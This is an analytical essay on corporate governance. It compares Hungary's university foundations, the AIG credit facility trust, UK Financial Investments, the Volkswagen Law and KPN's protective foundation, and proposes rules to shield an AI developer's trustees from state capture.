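Hungary shows how rules that protect trustees can also preserve a captured board. Under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 until 2026, the state handed most of its universities and much other property to foundations known by the Hungarian abbreviation *kekva*. The government picked the first trustees, who included serving ministers and other allies, and set no end date for their terms. It also gave up its rights as founder, which let the trustees choose their own successors.

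Under a 2020 amendment to Hungary's constitution, only a two-thirds vote in parliament can change the rules for these foundations. The government presented the foundations as a way to free universities from day-to-day politics, but an opposition that won only an ordinary majority would have been left with Orbán's trustees for as long as they chose to stay. Anthropic's Trust has the same main elements, with the company as the founder.

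The European Union could not dismiss the trustees, so it withheld money. In December 2022 its member governments barred new EU funding commitments to the foundations and the institutions they ran, citing conflicts of interest. This shut their universities out of new grants from Erasmus+, which pays for exchanges, and Horizon Europe, which pays for research. Ministers left the boards in 2023, but the EU considered the remaining safeguards insufficient and kept the ban. Much of the harm fell on students and researchers, and the boards stayed in control for more than three years.

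An election changed this in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament. In June the new government presented a bill to unlock EU money. It would abolish 15 foundations that did not run universities, including Mathias Corvinus Collegium, a wealthy college close to Orbán (Haász (2026), in *Benyújtotta a kormány az uniós források hazahozatalához szükséges törvényjavaslatot*). Parliament passed the laws on EU funds on 23 June. Pester Lloyd's *Parlament beschließt EU-Fonds-Gesetze und Medienreform* (2026) reports a vote of 142 to 39 that day, above the 133 needed for two-thirds of the 199 seats.

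The plan that followed, described in Portfolio.hu's *Döntött a kormány* (2026), gave the founders' rights to ministers and appointed commissioners to oversee the winding-up. The state audit office had found that the foundations held more than 3,000 billion forints (roughly €8 billion) of public assets. By mid-July, the list of foundations due to close at the end of July had grown to 16, according to Tüske (2026), in *Hivatalos*. The foundations that run universities will last until 1 August 2027.

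At the start of September the Hungarian government formally took over the assets and rights of several dozen foundations. PCh24.pl's *Węgry* (2026) says this was one of 27 conditions for receiving €16 billion from the EU, and that lawsuits are likely.

Magyar's government could undo the arrangement only because it had won a two-thirds majority. With 60% of the seats, it would have had a clear mandate from voters but no power to remove a single trustee. The two-thirds rule depended only on the number of votes, so it protected boards whether or not they deserved it. Anthropic's 85% threshold has the same weakness.

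The remedy also carried risks, because trustees who know when their powers will end have time to use them. Népszava's *Gyorsan fel akarja számolni a Magyar Péter kabinetje* (2026) mentions that Magyar publicly warned the boards not to strip the foundations of their assets at the last moment. At an AI developer, outgoing trustees could use that time to replace directors, who might then sell or hand over a model before their successors arrived.

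The reform also put ministers back in charge for the time being. The justice minister, Márta Görög, promised to restore the universities' autonomy (Portfolio.hu, *Az igazságügyi miniszter elárulta, hogyan kerülhet vissza az államhoz*, 2026), and the plan gives them back the decisions that the boards used to make. But in July the government had not chosen a permanent model for running them. A future government with the same majority and worse intentions could use the same method against boards that really were independent.

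The Hungarian state created its foundations and gave them public property, so it had a much stronger claim to take them back than a state would have against trustees set up by a private company, as with Anthropic's Trust. The EU could also withhold billions of euros from Hungary, and no outside body has comparable leverage over an American AI developer. Hungarian voters could supply the missing two-thirds majority, while only stockholders can vote to end Anthropic's Trust. If a state used a blocking minority to keep captured trustees in place, the other stockholders would have to wait until it sold its shares or its voters chose a different government.

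## Earlier trustee and supermajority rules in companies with state shareholders

Hungary's government filled the boards of its university foundations and then protected those boards with a two-thirds rule. Other governments have used trustees or special voting thresholds inside ordinary companies, where stockholders and courts could resist them. In three of the four cases below, a state owned the shares or was to receive the money from them. The fourth, at the Dutch telecoms company KPN, involved a private bidder, but it is the only one in which an independent body used its own votes against a large stockholder.

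| | Votes | Who chose the people casting them | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG Credit Facility Trust | 77.9% of a US insurer | The Federal Reserve Bank of New York | 2009 to 2011 |
| UK Financial Investments | At the peak, about 70% of one bank and 43% of another | The British Treasury | 2008 to 2018 |
| Volkswagen Law | About 20%, held by Lower Saxony | The region's elected government | Since 1960, amended in 2008 |
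| KPN's protective foundation | Just under 50% | The foundation's own board | August 2013 to early 2014 |

### Why the government's AIG shares went into a trust

In September 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) was about to go bankrupt. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional arm of the US central bank, lent it $85 billion and demanded almost 80% of the company in return. Three trustees later held the votes attached to that stake, for the sole benefit of the US Treasury.

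The New York Fed says it wanted to keep its officials away from the votes because they had confidential information about other companies, including AIG's customers and trading partners, and because they regulated banks and helped to set monetary policy. The New York Fed's *FRBNY Amicus Brief in Federal Circuit* (2015), filed in a later lawsuit, traces the idea of using a trust to the collapse of the bank BCCI in the early 1990s, when a court used one to separate several healthy banks from their failed owner.

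Judge Thomas Wheeler (2015) gives a less flattering explanation in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States*, the case that AIG's former main stockholder, Starr, brought against the government. He found that officials doubted whether the New York Fed or the Treasury could legally own AIG's voting stock, and used the trust to get round the problem. They also wanted to avoid a stockholder vote. In November 2008 one of the New York Fed's outside lawyers wrote that they had found a structure that gave the trust control without a vote.

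The two explanations are compatible. In its brief, the New York Fed said that because of the trust, there was no need to settle whether the Fed itself could hold the shares. A trustee body can thus give a state the benefit of a controlling stake that the law may not let it own directly.

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time, testified that nobody had presented the trust to its Board of Governors for approval. According to the New York Fed, the board's top lawyer had checked with Bernanke that the trust fell within what the governors had already authorised. Bernanke joined Anthropic's Trust in 2026.

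### How AIG's trustees got their posts and what bound them

The New York Fed chose the three trustees after consulting the Treasury Department, and all three had links to the Federal Reserve. Chester Feldberg had worked at the New York Fed for 36 years. Jill Considine had spent six years on its board. Douglas Foshee, who ran a natural gas company, chaired the Houston branch of the Dallas Fed while he was a trustee.

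The independence rule in the New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) barred trustees from working for the New York Fed, the Treasury Department or AIG, and from having a material financial interest in the New York Fed or AIG. It expressly allowed a Federal Reserve pension and did not cover investments in AIG's trading partners. Feldberg, one of the trustees, told Congress that he owned stock in Barclays, whose American business he had chaired until 2008. Barclays had received $8.5 billion through the AIG rescue, but Feldberg said he had taken no part in any discussion of those payments.

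Once in office, the trustees were hard to dismiss. The New York Fed could remove a trustee who faced charges for a serious crime of dishonesty, or whom it reasonably found untrustworthy or neglectful of their duties, but not because it disliked their business judgment. The trustees had no fixed terms, whereas Anthropic's trustees need to be renewed every year. The trust itself was less secure. Neither the New York Fed nor the trustees could revoke it, but the Board of Governors could, by withdrawing or changing its authorisation for the rescue.

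The agreement dictated the trustees' votes on several charter amendments. For example, they had to support raising the number of common shares AIG could issue from 5 billion to 19 billion, and ranking a later Treasury investment ahead of the trust's own stock. They had full discretion on other matters.

The AIG trustees had bargained for some of their discretion. In October 2008, before signing, they sent the New York Fed a memo questioning how independent they would be. Under an early draft of the agreement, they were to consider AIG's ability to repay the government and the effect of its management on financial markets. The final agreement kept both points but described them as the New York Fed's "nonbinding views". Candidates for a trusteeship have the most leverage before they accept, when the government still needs them to agree.

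AIG's trustees could not elect to the board anyone who had been an officer, director or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury Department within the past year, and they could not become directors themselves. The published descriptions of Anthropic's Trust include no comparable restriction on government officials.

Other terms limited the trustees' independence from the New York Fed. They needed its approval to sell any shares, and they had to send it the minutes of their meetings and meet its representatives at least quarterly. It also controlled the defence of any lawsuit against them. If they found the agreement unclear, they could wait for its written instructions, which they then had to follow.

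#### Whose interests the trustees served

At a May 2009 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *AIG* (2009), the law professor J.W. Verret criticised the trustees' duty to act "in or not opposed to" the Treasury's best interests. A fund manager, by contrast, has to maximise the value of the investment. Verret feared that a duty to the Treasury would let a government use financial companies for political ends, for instance by having them subsidise loans in states with close elections.

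Foshee replied that the beneficiary was the Treasury in the sense of the public purse, not the department, and he took that to mean taxpayers. The agreement supports him, since any money the trust paid out had to go into the government's general fund. But this did not answer Verret's second argument, that even the public purse can gain from something that makes AIG less valuable. If AIG paid for a programme that the government would otherwise have funded, the budget would improve at the expense of the company's other stockholders.

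The same ambiguity would matter at an AI developer. Trustees who must serve "the public" can refuse a minister's request by saying that it isn't in the public's interest. If their duty is to the treasury or the state, that refusal is harder to defend.

### How independent AIG's trustees were in practice

By the time the trustees received the shares on 4 March 2009, the government had made the most important decisions about AIG. It had replaced the chief executive, Robert Willumstad, with Edward Liddy on the day it agreed the loan, before discussing the change with AIG's board. Hundreds of officials and outside advisers monitored the company. The New York Fed had also taken over talks with banks that AIG owed money, and those banks received full value.

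Wheeler concluded that the government controlled AIG, and cited officials who had talked at the time as if they owned it. The New York Fed objects that lenders routinely monitor borrowers and that Wheeler did not identify one occasion when it had overridden AIG's directors. But a lender with this much bargaining power has little need to override directors, and AIG's had accepted the new chief executive as one of the conditions of the loan.

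The trustees' main decision was whom to put on the board. They hired a search firm and recommended five new directors for election at the annual meeting in June 2009. According to the New York Fed's brief, the Fed suggested no candidates, and the trustees rejected every name on a separate list from the Treasury Department. This is the strongest evidence of the trustees' independence. The New York Fed was defending its own arrangement, but its brief cites sworn testimony by two of the trustees.

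Wheeler faulted the trustees for consulting the New York Fed before voting. According to the brief, they had already picked their candidates by then. If so, the consultation is weak evidence against them, because they were hearing a large lender's opinion of a finished list rather than letting it choose the candidates.

The trustees had much less influence on strategy. Considine told the committee that they had commented on AIG's restructuring plan, but Feldberg thought it could go ahead only if the Federal Reserve and the Treasury accepted it, since it might need more of their money. Feldberg described the trustees as "basically a staff of three". They had a law firm and someone to handle the press, but chose not to hire their own financial analysts because AIG and the government already had so many.

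That saved taxpayers money, but it meant the trustees relied on analysis by the people they might need to challenge. Wheeler found that the trustees did not attend AIG's board meetings and received information about the company through the New York Fed. According to the brief, they also met regularly with AIG's managers, accountants and auditors.

Darrell Issa, the senior Republican on the committee, asked whether the trustees could separate AIG's healthy businesses from its debts to the government if that would make the shares more valuable. Considine said the government could not dismiss them for doing so, but that they would have to consider the limits of their role and respect AIG's board. No such case arose, so the trustees' independence was never tested on a decision that would have cost the government a lot of money.

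Congress could not easily check the trustees' work either. By May 2009 the government had provided more than $180 billion to AIG, and the committee was asking how the three trustees were looking after the resulting stake. When Representative Dennis Kucinich asked for the minutes of their meetings, the best record of their work, Feldberg said he would have to consult the New York Fed, which had appointed the trustees, because he believed the minutes belonged to it.

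#### A class vote that never took place

AIG's ordinary stockholders also had a protection that did not depend on the trustees. Delaware law gave them a separate vote on any increase in the number of common shares the company could issue. After some of them sued in November 2008, AIG told a Delaware court that it would hold that vote before any such increase.

In June 2009 AIG's stockholders approved a reverse split, which replaced every 20 shares with one. AIG wanted to raise its share price to stay listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The split reduced the number of shares in circulation but not the number AIG was allowed to issue, which freed almost 5 billion shares for later use. When the government exchanged its preferred stock for common stock in January 2011, AIG had enough spare shares and did not need a separate vote to authorize more.

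Starr suspected a plan to avoid the vote, but Wheeler found too little evidence of such a plan. Starr itself had voted for the split, as had holders of 85% of the common shares voted. A separate vote on creating shares protects stockholders only while the company has few unissued shares left.

### How the AIG trust ended

Foshee resigned in February 2010, and the New York Fed chose the fund manager Peter Langerman to succeed him, according to the New York Fed's *Statement Regarding Appointment of New Trustee to AIG Credit Facility Trust* (2010). On 14 January 2011 the trust converted its stock into common shares, passed them to the Treasury and in effect dissolved, as Yale New Bagehot's *Ad-Hoc Capital Injections* describes. These shares and stock from the Treasury's other investments gave it 92.1% of AIG, which it owned directly rather than through trustees. The Treasury had sold all its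 shares by December 2012, and the government made a profit of $22.7 billion.

The courts never settled whether the trustees had been independent. Starr had sued the New York Fed separately in New York, claiming that the Fed controlled AIG and had neglected its duties to stockholders. A judge dismissed that case in 2012, partly because Starr had not adequately alleged control (Steptoe's *Starr lawsuit against NY Fed over AIG bailout dismissed*). The judge also held that two trustees' former ties to the New York Fed were no legal reason to doubt their independence. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on different grounds, holding that federal law displaced the duties a controlling party would normally owe under Delaware law (Justia's *Starr Int'l Co. v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York*, 2014).

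Wheeler took nearly the opposite view of control in 2015. He ruled that the New York Fed had no authority to demand stock in exchange for the loan, but he awarded the stockholders nothing. In 2017 another appeals court held that the stockholders had no standing to bring that claim (Justia's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017)).

Stockholders spent years in court without getting compensation or a final answer. The 2014 ruling treated the rescue as a conflict between a company's private duties and a public agency's legal responsibilities, and it gave priority to the agency's responsibilities. That should worry anyone who expects private investors to restrain a state that takes over an AI developer in an emergency.

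The evidence suggests that AIG's trustees were independent in choosing directors, but much less so in selling shares, getting information and deciding what AIG should do. The job security in their agreement probably helped them choose directors independently, as did the government's wish to be seen to stay out of AIG's boardroom. The government also had less reason to interfere with the board because it already had so much power as a lender.

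### UK Financial Investments

Britain rescued its banks in the same months but did not use trustees. In November 2008 the Treasury set up a company, UK Financial Investments (UKFI), to manage its bank shares. At the peak the government held about 70% of the votes at Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and 43% at Lloyds. Its economic interest in RBS was larger, up to 84%, because some of its shares normally carried no votes.

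The Treasury owned all of UK Financial Investments (UKFI) and appointed its chair. People from the financial industry held most of the board seats, alongside a Treasury official. UKFI had to manage the government's bank shares commercially, protect and create value for taxpayers, and leave daily management to the banks. It also had to consider financial stability and competition. Ministers decided when to sell the shares.

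UKFI therefore had a clear mandate but little protection, because ministers who disliked how it carried out the mandate could change it or replace the people. AIG's trustees, by contrast, could have kept rejecting the Treasury Department's candidates without giving anyone grounds to dismiss them.

Bankers' pay caused the most visible trouble. In 2009 RBS needed the government to insure its worst assets, and in return the Treasury got a say over that year's bonuses. RBS's directors took legal advice on whether they would have to resign if the Treasury blocked bonuses they thought necessary. The Treasury's power came from the insurance contract, so UKFI's promise to stay out of daily management did not restrict it.

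Two years later the board awarded Stephen Hester, the chief executive, a bonus of nearly £1 million in shares. No stockholder had voted against the award, but he gave it up in January 2012 after a public outcry and the threat of a vote in the House of Commons.

UKFI used its votes more directly in 2014. New EU rules limited bankers' bonuses to one year's salary unless shareholders approved a limit of up to two years' salary. UKFI told RBS it would vote against the higher limit, and RBS dropped the proposal. The Treasury publicly supported the refusal. UKFI may have judged for itself that larger bonuses were a poor use of money at a bank that was still making losses, or it may have known what ministers wanted. Outsiders cannot tell which, because UKFI never had to explain a vote that ministers opposed.

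In 2013, a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the government was interfering in RBS despite its supposed distance from the bank, and called for UKFI's abolition. Abolition would have made responsibility clearer, since voters could then have blamed ministers for decisions they were influencing anyway. The government kept UKFI, arguing that it brought commercial expertise and some separation from politics.

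Another Treasury-owned company, UK Government Investments, had taken over UKFI's work by 2018. The government sold its last Lloyds shares in 2017 and its last shares in RBS, by then renamed NatWest, in May 2025. It recovered roughly £10 billion less than it had put into RBS. UKFI's defenders can fairly say that ministers never used the government's shares to run the bank, though critics can reply that ministers got much of what they wanted by other means.

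### The Volkswagen Law

The German state of Lower Saxony has influenced Volkswagen for more than 60 years with about a fifth of the votes. West Germany sold most of the company to the public in 1960 and passed a special law to go with the sale. The federal government and Lower Saxony each kept a stake, but the federal government later sold its own.

The original law gave public owners three advantages:

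- No stockholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned.
- Decisions that need 75% of the votes at other German companies needed more than 80% at Volkswagen.
- The federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board, which chooses and oversees the managers, for as long as they owned any shares.

At an ordinary German company, a stockholder needs more than 25% to be sure of blocking a major decision such as a change to the company's articles. At Volkswagen, 20% is enough, and Lower Saxony owns roughly that much. The law does not mention Lower Saxony in connection with the threshold, and any other holder of 20% could use it too.

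Lower Saxony's government votes the state's Volkswagen shares, and its premier and another minister usually sit on the company's supervisory board. As board members they must act in Volkswagen's interest, but they also answer to voters in a region where Volkswagen is the largest private employer. Nobody has tried to insulate the shares from politics, and supporters of the Volkswagen Law see regional influence as its purpose.

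Lower Saxony's most serious challenge came from Porsche, then a much smaller carmaker. By January 2009 Porsche had bought more than half of Volkswagen's voting shares and planned to reach 75%. At most German companies, a 75% stake would have been enough to pass a domination agreement, which lets a parent company instruct its subsidiary's managers and use its cash. At Volkswagen, the agreement needed more than 80%, and Lower Saxony refused to support it. Porsche had borrowed heavily to buy the shares, and when credit became scarce in the financial crisis, it could not continue the takeover. Volkswagen eventually bought Porsche's car business.

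It is hard to say how much of this was due to the law, because Porsche might have run out of money anyway. But without the higher threshold, Porsche would have been much closer to its goal, and Lower Saxony would have needed allies to stop it.

#### The two EU rulings

The European Commission argued that the law discouraged investors from other EU countries. On 23 October 2007 the EU's Court of Justice agreed and ruled that the law breached the free movement of capital. The court objected to the guaranteed board seats and to the 20% voting cap combined with the 80% threshold. Together, the cap and the threshold let public owners block major decisions with a smaller investment than general company law required, while stopping anyone else from outvoting them.

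Germany removed the cap and the guaranteed seats in 2008 but kept the threshold. The Commission went back to court to seek fines and lost on 22 October 2013. The court interpreted its earlier judgment to mean that the cap and the threshold were unlawful only in combination. Because the second case was about whether Germany had complied with the first judgment, the court did not decide whether an 80% threshold would be lawful on its own.

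Volkswagen's articles of association also require a majority of more than 80%, and they let Lower Saxony appoint two supervisory board members while it owns at least 15% of the voting shares. The court had struck down this appointment right when it was set by law, but shareholders later approved it as a company rule.

Porsche's holding company, which the Porsche and Piëch families control, now has more than half of Volkswagen's votes, but Lower Saxony can still block changes that need more than 80%. The state has more influence on ordinary business through its two seats on the 20-member supervisory board. Employees' representatives hold ten seats, so together they and the state have a majority. The law also requires two-thirds of the board to approve building or moving a factory, so the employees can block either by themselves. When Volkswagen considered closing German plants in 2024, Lower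 Saxony's premier, Stephan Weil, opposed it. The deal that December avoided immediate closures, though the company planned to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030.

Volkswagen also had influence over the state government. In 2015, during the scandal over the company's manipulated emissions tests, Weil's office sent it a draft of his speech on the scandal before he gave the speech to the regional parliament. Weil said Volkswagen was only checking facts. A government that depends on a company for jobs and tax revenue has reasons to protect it from criticism, including criticism that the government's own officials ought to make.

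### The foundation that protected KPN

Many Dutch companies have a protective foundation, a separate legal body that can acquire a large block of votes if someone tries to take the company over. Its board must be independent of the company and typically fills its own vacancies, as Anthropic's trustees do. The foundation normally owns no shares but has an option to buy newly issued preference shares, which carry many votes for a small payment.

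KPN's foundation had to protect the company's interests, including those of its stockholders and employees. In August 2013 América Móvil, Carlos Slim's Mexican company, announced that it would bid for all of KPN. It already owned nearly 30%. On 29 August the foundation exercised its option and obtained just under half of all votes. This roughly halved América Móvil's voting power, to about 15%, although it kept all its shares.

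The foundation complained that América Móvil had announced its bid without first agreeing terms with KPN, and pointed to KPN's importance to Dutch society as the owner of vital telecoms networks. The foundation did not need permission to act from the government, KPN's managers or other shareholders. América Móvil withdrew its bid in October after failing to reach an agreement with KPN, and KPN cancelled the foundation's shares early in 2014.

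Critics of such foundations argue that they protect poor managers and deprive stockholders of a good price. A time limit partly answers this objection. Under Dutch takeover law, anyone who gains 30% of a listed company's votes normally has to bid for the remaining shares. A protective foundation is exempt for up to two years, which gives the company time to negotiate or look for alternatives. Because the exemption expires, trustees who have captured a foundation, or have been captured by someone else, cannot use its votes to control the company indefinitely.

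América Móvil, a private bidder, needed other stockholders to sell, and it could give up and keep its investment. A state that met the same resistance could change the law or the company's licences. The Dutch state could also no longer block a bid itself, because it had given up its golden share in KPN in 2005 while the European Commission was challenging the share in court. The foundation's decision in 2013 therefore suited a government that had its own concerns about foreign control. The Netherlands later passed a law that lets ministers block unwanted takeovers of telecoms companies, which makes a foundation less necessary.

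### What the four cases support

None of these cases involved a state shareholder that wanted to get rid of independent trustees. AIG's trustees and UKFI voted shares for the state, Lower Saxony used a high threshold for its own benefit, and KPN's foundation resisted a private company. None of them is a close precedent for the situation Anthropic's Trust would face if a government bought 40% of the company's Class A shares.

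The cases suggest that votes matter more when a company does not need public money. AIG and RBS needed it, and their governments could influence pay or management through loans and insurance contracts. Volkswagen did not depend on Lower Saxony for money in 2009, so the 80% threshold made a real difference. Anthropic, which raised a record sum in November 2026, is in this respect more like Volkswagen than AIG. Its voting rules would lose much of their importance if it needed a rescue.

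Secure tenure may also help. AIG's trustees could lose their posts only for misconduct or neglect, and they turned down the Treasury Department's candidates. UKFI had no such protection, and it is not known to have openly defied ministers in any vote. But the two cases also differed in their people, companies and political pressures, so they cannot show that tenure explains the contrast.

Four cases are a small sample, and they are among the best known because someone sued, held a hearing or launched a bid. Trustees who quietly resisted a government, or quietly gave in, would have left much less evidence. In the two rescues, the governments also wanted to recover their money and give up their stakes. The AIG trust lasted only two years, and Britain looked for buyers during much of the time UKFI existed. A government that bought into an AI developer for military or economic power would have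 less reason to sell, and might behave more like Lower Saxony, which has kept its stake since 1960.

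## What would have to change for a publicly owned developer

Lower Saxony has held Volkswagen shares since 1960, and a government that wanted lasting influence over AI could keep a stake just as long. A publicly owned developer's rules therefore have to work while the state is the largest owner. They also have to deal with all three routes to capture: choosing the trustees, overriding them with votes, and bypassing them. Most provisions close only one of them.

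### Limiting the state's votes

The simplest change is to give the state shares without votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N stock. A state that held only such shares could not vote to override the trustees or to stop others from overriding them.

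A government without votes in the developer could still bypass the trustees. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models, and about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts also determine when Anthropic can draw promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to put pressure on the company. But a government would also have contracts with the developer, as well as control over permits and the power to make law.

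If a state's non-voting shares gained votes when sold, as Anthropic's Class N shares generally do, the state could give votes to its allies by selling them shares. The shares should therefore stay non-voting for some years after a sale. Buyers would pay less for them, and taxpayers would bear that loss. The public would also carry the risks of ownership without the votes that shareholders usually use to protect their investment.

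An ownership cap limits the size of the stake instead. Amazon, for example, holds notes that it can convert into Anthropic shares only while its stake is no more than 12%. Full conversion would have taken it to 23.6%, so the cap made a difference. However, Amazon could have waived the cap. Its stake is also above 12% anyway, so the cap seems to restrict one way of acquiring shares rather than the total.

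The excess could matter to a state. If Class A made up 70% of Anthropic's economic shares and a state bought Amazon's whole stake, the converted shares would give it about 17% of Class A. That is enough to block a vote that needs 85% of the class, while a 12% stake would fall just short.

A cap on a state's stake would have to count the shares of ministries, sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and state-owned banks together. Votes above the limit should lapse automatically, and the state should have no power to waive the limit. If the state already owns more than half the company, the cap has to apply to votes instead of shares, as Volkswagen's old 20% limit did. If an override requires 85% of the votes, the state would need to stay below 15% of the counted votes. The main drawback of a cap on shares would come in a crisis, when the state might be the only investor willing to put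 in enough money.

A charter could also let the state vote on ordinary matters but exclude its votes from any override. OpenAI has a comparable rule for removing directors, which Fried and Reiter read as counting only the shares that the Foundation does not own. On that reading, the other stockholders need two-thirds of their own votes to remove a director, and the Foundation's ordinary shares do not help it keep that director in office. If the rule counted every share, the other stockholders would have needed about 90% of their own votes at the 2025 recapitalisation, when the Foundation owned 26%.

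Excluding a large shareholder's votes gives the other shareholders more power. If a state owns 51% of a company and the state's votes do not count, the holders of the remaining 49% decide. A shareholder with more than 7.35% of the company would hold over 15% of the counted votes, enough to block an 85% override alone. That shareholder might be a defence contractor that depends on the state. Lowering the threshold to two-thirds would raise the stake needed to block an override to just over 16.3% of the company.

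A state's votes could instead always split in the same proportions as everyone else's. The votes of the founders' share at Anthropic split this way when the founders cannot agree. The state would not influence which way the result went, but its shares would magnify the choices of the shareholders who vote. Suppose the state owns 51%, only 60% of the other votes are cast, and 90% of those favour an override. The votes in favour would then be 72% of all outstanding votes. If the rule excluded the state's shares entirely, the votes in favour would be 54% of the other outstanding votes.

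#### Separate majorities

A charter can require separate majorities of the state, private stockholders and employees instead of counting all votes together. Anthropic's employees already have their own voting class.

If an override needs all three groups, each group, including the state, can veto it. The state could then protect a captured trustee body for as long as it wanted. If any two groups are enough, the state can neither override the trustees alone nor block the other two groups. A single voting threshold cannot impose both limits when one holder has half the votes or more.

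Employees with stock and private investors may share an interest that the trustees are supposed to resist, since both would gain from the early release of a profitable model. The state could also try to win employees' votes by threatening the jobs at a factory or research centre. Secret ballots make it easier for employees to vote against their managers, but they do not protect employees from a threat to everyone's jobs.

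### Choosing and protecting trustees

When sitting trustees choose their successors, a government that wins over most of them can keep control indefinitely. This is harder if several outside bodies appoint the trustees, provided the same party does not control those bodies. Using several bodies also causes more vacancies and delays, because any of them can fail to appoint someone. Trustees may also come to see themselves as delegates of whoever appointed them, with the employees' trustee defending jobs and the investors' trustee defending profits.

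With one-year terms, as at Anthropic, the other trustees decide every year whether each trustee stays. This protects the company from a negligent trustee, but it also lets the others drop a lone dissenter. With a single long term, trustees don't have to please anyone to keep their seats. If the terms end at different times, a government also cannot replace all the trustees in one year. The drawback is that replacing trustees takes longer, both after voters elect a new government and when a trustee does the job poorly.

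Fixed terms give trustees little protection if a minister can dismiss them whenever they disagree. The trustees who held the US government's shares in the insurer AIG were protected because they could be removed only for cause, and they turned down the Treasury's candidates for the board. A publicly owned developer's trust agreement should list the causes for removal: serious crimes, incapacity, persistent absence and undisclosed conflicts of interest. It should not include "loss of confidence", which would let an appointing body dismiss a trustee for any disagreement. A court should decide whether there is cause.

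In the United States, a rule that trustees can be removed only for cause would be safer in a private trust agreement than in a statute. Since the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, Congress probably cannot stop the president from removing trustees at will if their work counts as executive power. In any country, such a rule would also let honest trustees with bad judgment keep their seats.

Conflict-of-interest rules have to cover officials as well as investors. One version would bar anyone who had held political or senior government office in the previous three years from becoming a trustee. For three years after leaving, trustees could not work for the state, the developer or a state-owned business. These rules would remove the most obvious rewards for obeying the government, but they would not protect trustees from threats, and they would exclude many people who understand national security.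 Few people can go three years without a job in their field, so the trust would probably have to pay former trustees during that period.

Fried and Reiter argue that a company cannot reward trustees for reaching a goal as open-ended as benefiting society. Pay therefore cannot do much to improve trustees' conduct, and the company has to rely on selection, conflict rules and the threat of removal instead of the bonuses and stock it uses for ordinary executives.

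### Enforcement

Anthropic filed its trust and founder agreements with its listing documents in October 2026. Rijo reports that the same filing included heavily redacted commercial agreements, as securities rules allow for terms that a company considers both confidential and not material. The public would probably see even less of a contract to supply a ministry with a military model.

A publicly owned developer could publish in full every agreement that affects who chooses trustees or directors, or that gives the state special rights. Its charter could invalidate any such agreement that the company had kept secret. This would stop a government from gaining a say in appointments through a secret agreement, though it could still ask for one informally. The trustees would need to read the full text of any contract that has to stay secret. But the state issues security clearances, so it could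 refuse one to a trustee it disliked.

Someone must also be able to sue to enforce the arrangement. Anthropic, the trustees, the founders' company and large long-term stockholders can enforce Anthropic's Trust. At OpenAI, attorneys general have that job, but Fried and Reiter think they may lack the will, means or political influence to do it well. They also say it is unclear who else could sue the Foundation.

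For a publicly owned developer, the right to sue should extend to people with no stake in the company's profits or the state's plans. A trust agreement could name an outside organisation as an enforcer, which Delaware law already permits. It could also give standing to a set proportion of employees. Rivals and political campaigners would be tempted to use these suits to cause delay, so a judge might have to approve each one before it went ahead. Plaintiffs should be able to win court orders but not damages, which would keep out people who only wanted money.

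#### Paying for independence

Trustees need their own lawyers and engineers, and the source of their money affects what they want. Fried and Reiter describe two successful companies controlled by bodies with a mission. The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and uses income from the company to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors, other than employees' representatives, at the drug company Novo Nordisk and needs its dividends for medical research and other causes. Both bodies want the company to make money, so they seldom seriously conflict with investors.

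Funding the trustees from dividends is a strength at a chocolate company, but at an AI developer they would lose part of their budget whenever they delayed a profitable model. An annual grant from the state would be worse, since the finance ministry could cut it after any unwelcome decision.

An endowment that holds neither the developer's shares nor much of the state's debt would avoid both problems. If the trustees needed $50 million a year and could safely spend 4% of the fund annually, the fund would have to start with $1.25 billion. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's value of about $1.5 trillion at its listing. The fund would need outside auditors, because trustees who control more than a billion dollars and answer to no owners could waste it or spend it on friends.

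### Charter, contract or statute

A rule's protection depends on who can change it. The same words can be strong against an investor and almost useless against a legislature.

| Where the rule is | Who can change it | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | The board and stockholders, by the required majorities | A large stockholder | A legislature can change the corporate law behind it |
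| Contract | The parties, by agreement | A state that promises not to use its votes | A court may award money without enforcing the promise |
| Statute | A later legislature | Ministers and agencies | The next parliamentary majority |

The trustees' power to elect directors should be written into the charter. As long as their shares form a separate class that votes separately on changes to its rights, a state that holds most of the ordinary votes cannot remove that power by amending the charter. The state could still remove it by passing a law for that purpose.

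Contracts can bind the state to specific promises, for example never to buy voting shares, but a right to sue may achieve little. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors' powers came from a contract, and by May 2026 they and Unilever had been through three legal proceedings, one of which was still running. Meanwhile, the Israeli licensee had kept the sales rights that the directors opposed, and Unilever had spun off its whole ice cream business in 2025.

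Government promises are weaker still. In *United States v. Winstar*, a 1996 case, the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promises to savings banks after Congress changed the accounting rules they relied on. The banks could seek damages, but the new rules stayed in force. Trustees with no financial stake might have no loss to claim. A better contract, backed by a matching clause in the charter, could strip the state's shares of their remaining votes as soon as the state broke its promise, so that enforcement would not depend on winning damages.

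A statute can bind a minister but usually not a future legislature, which normally has the same power to make and repeal law as the one that passed it. Requiring a two-thirds majority for repeal rarely helps, because a later legislature can repeal that requirement by a simple majority and then repeal the rest of the act. It can also leave the act in place and pass a conflicting one, or cut off funding.

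Constitutional rules last longer than ordinary laws. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's oil fund, but ordinary law governs the yearly payment to residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. A constitutional rule for an AI developer would be much harder to bypass, but it would protect bad trustees as firmly as good ones, as Hungary's two-thirds rule for its university foundations did.

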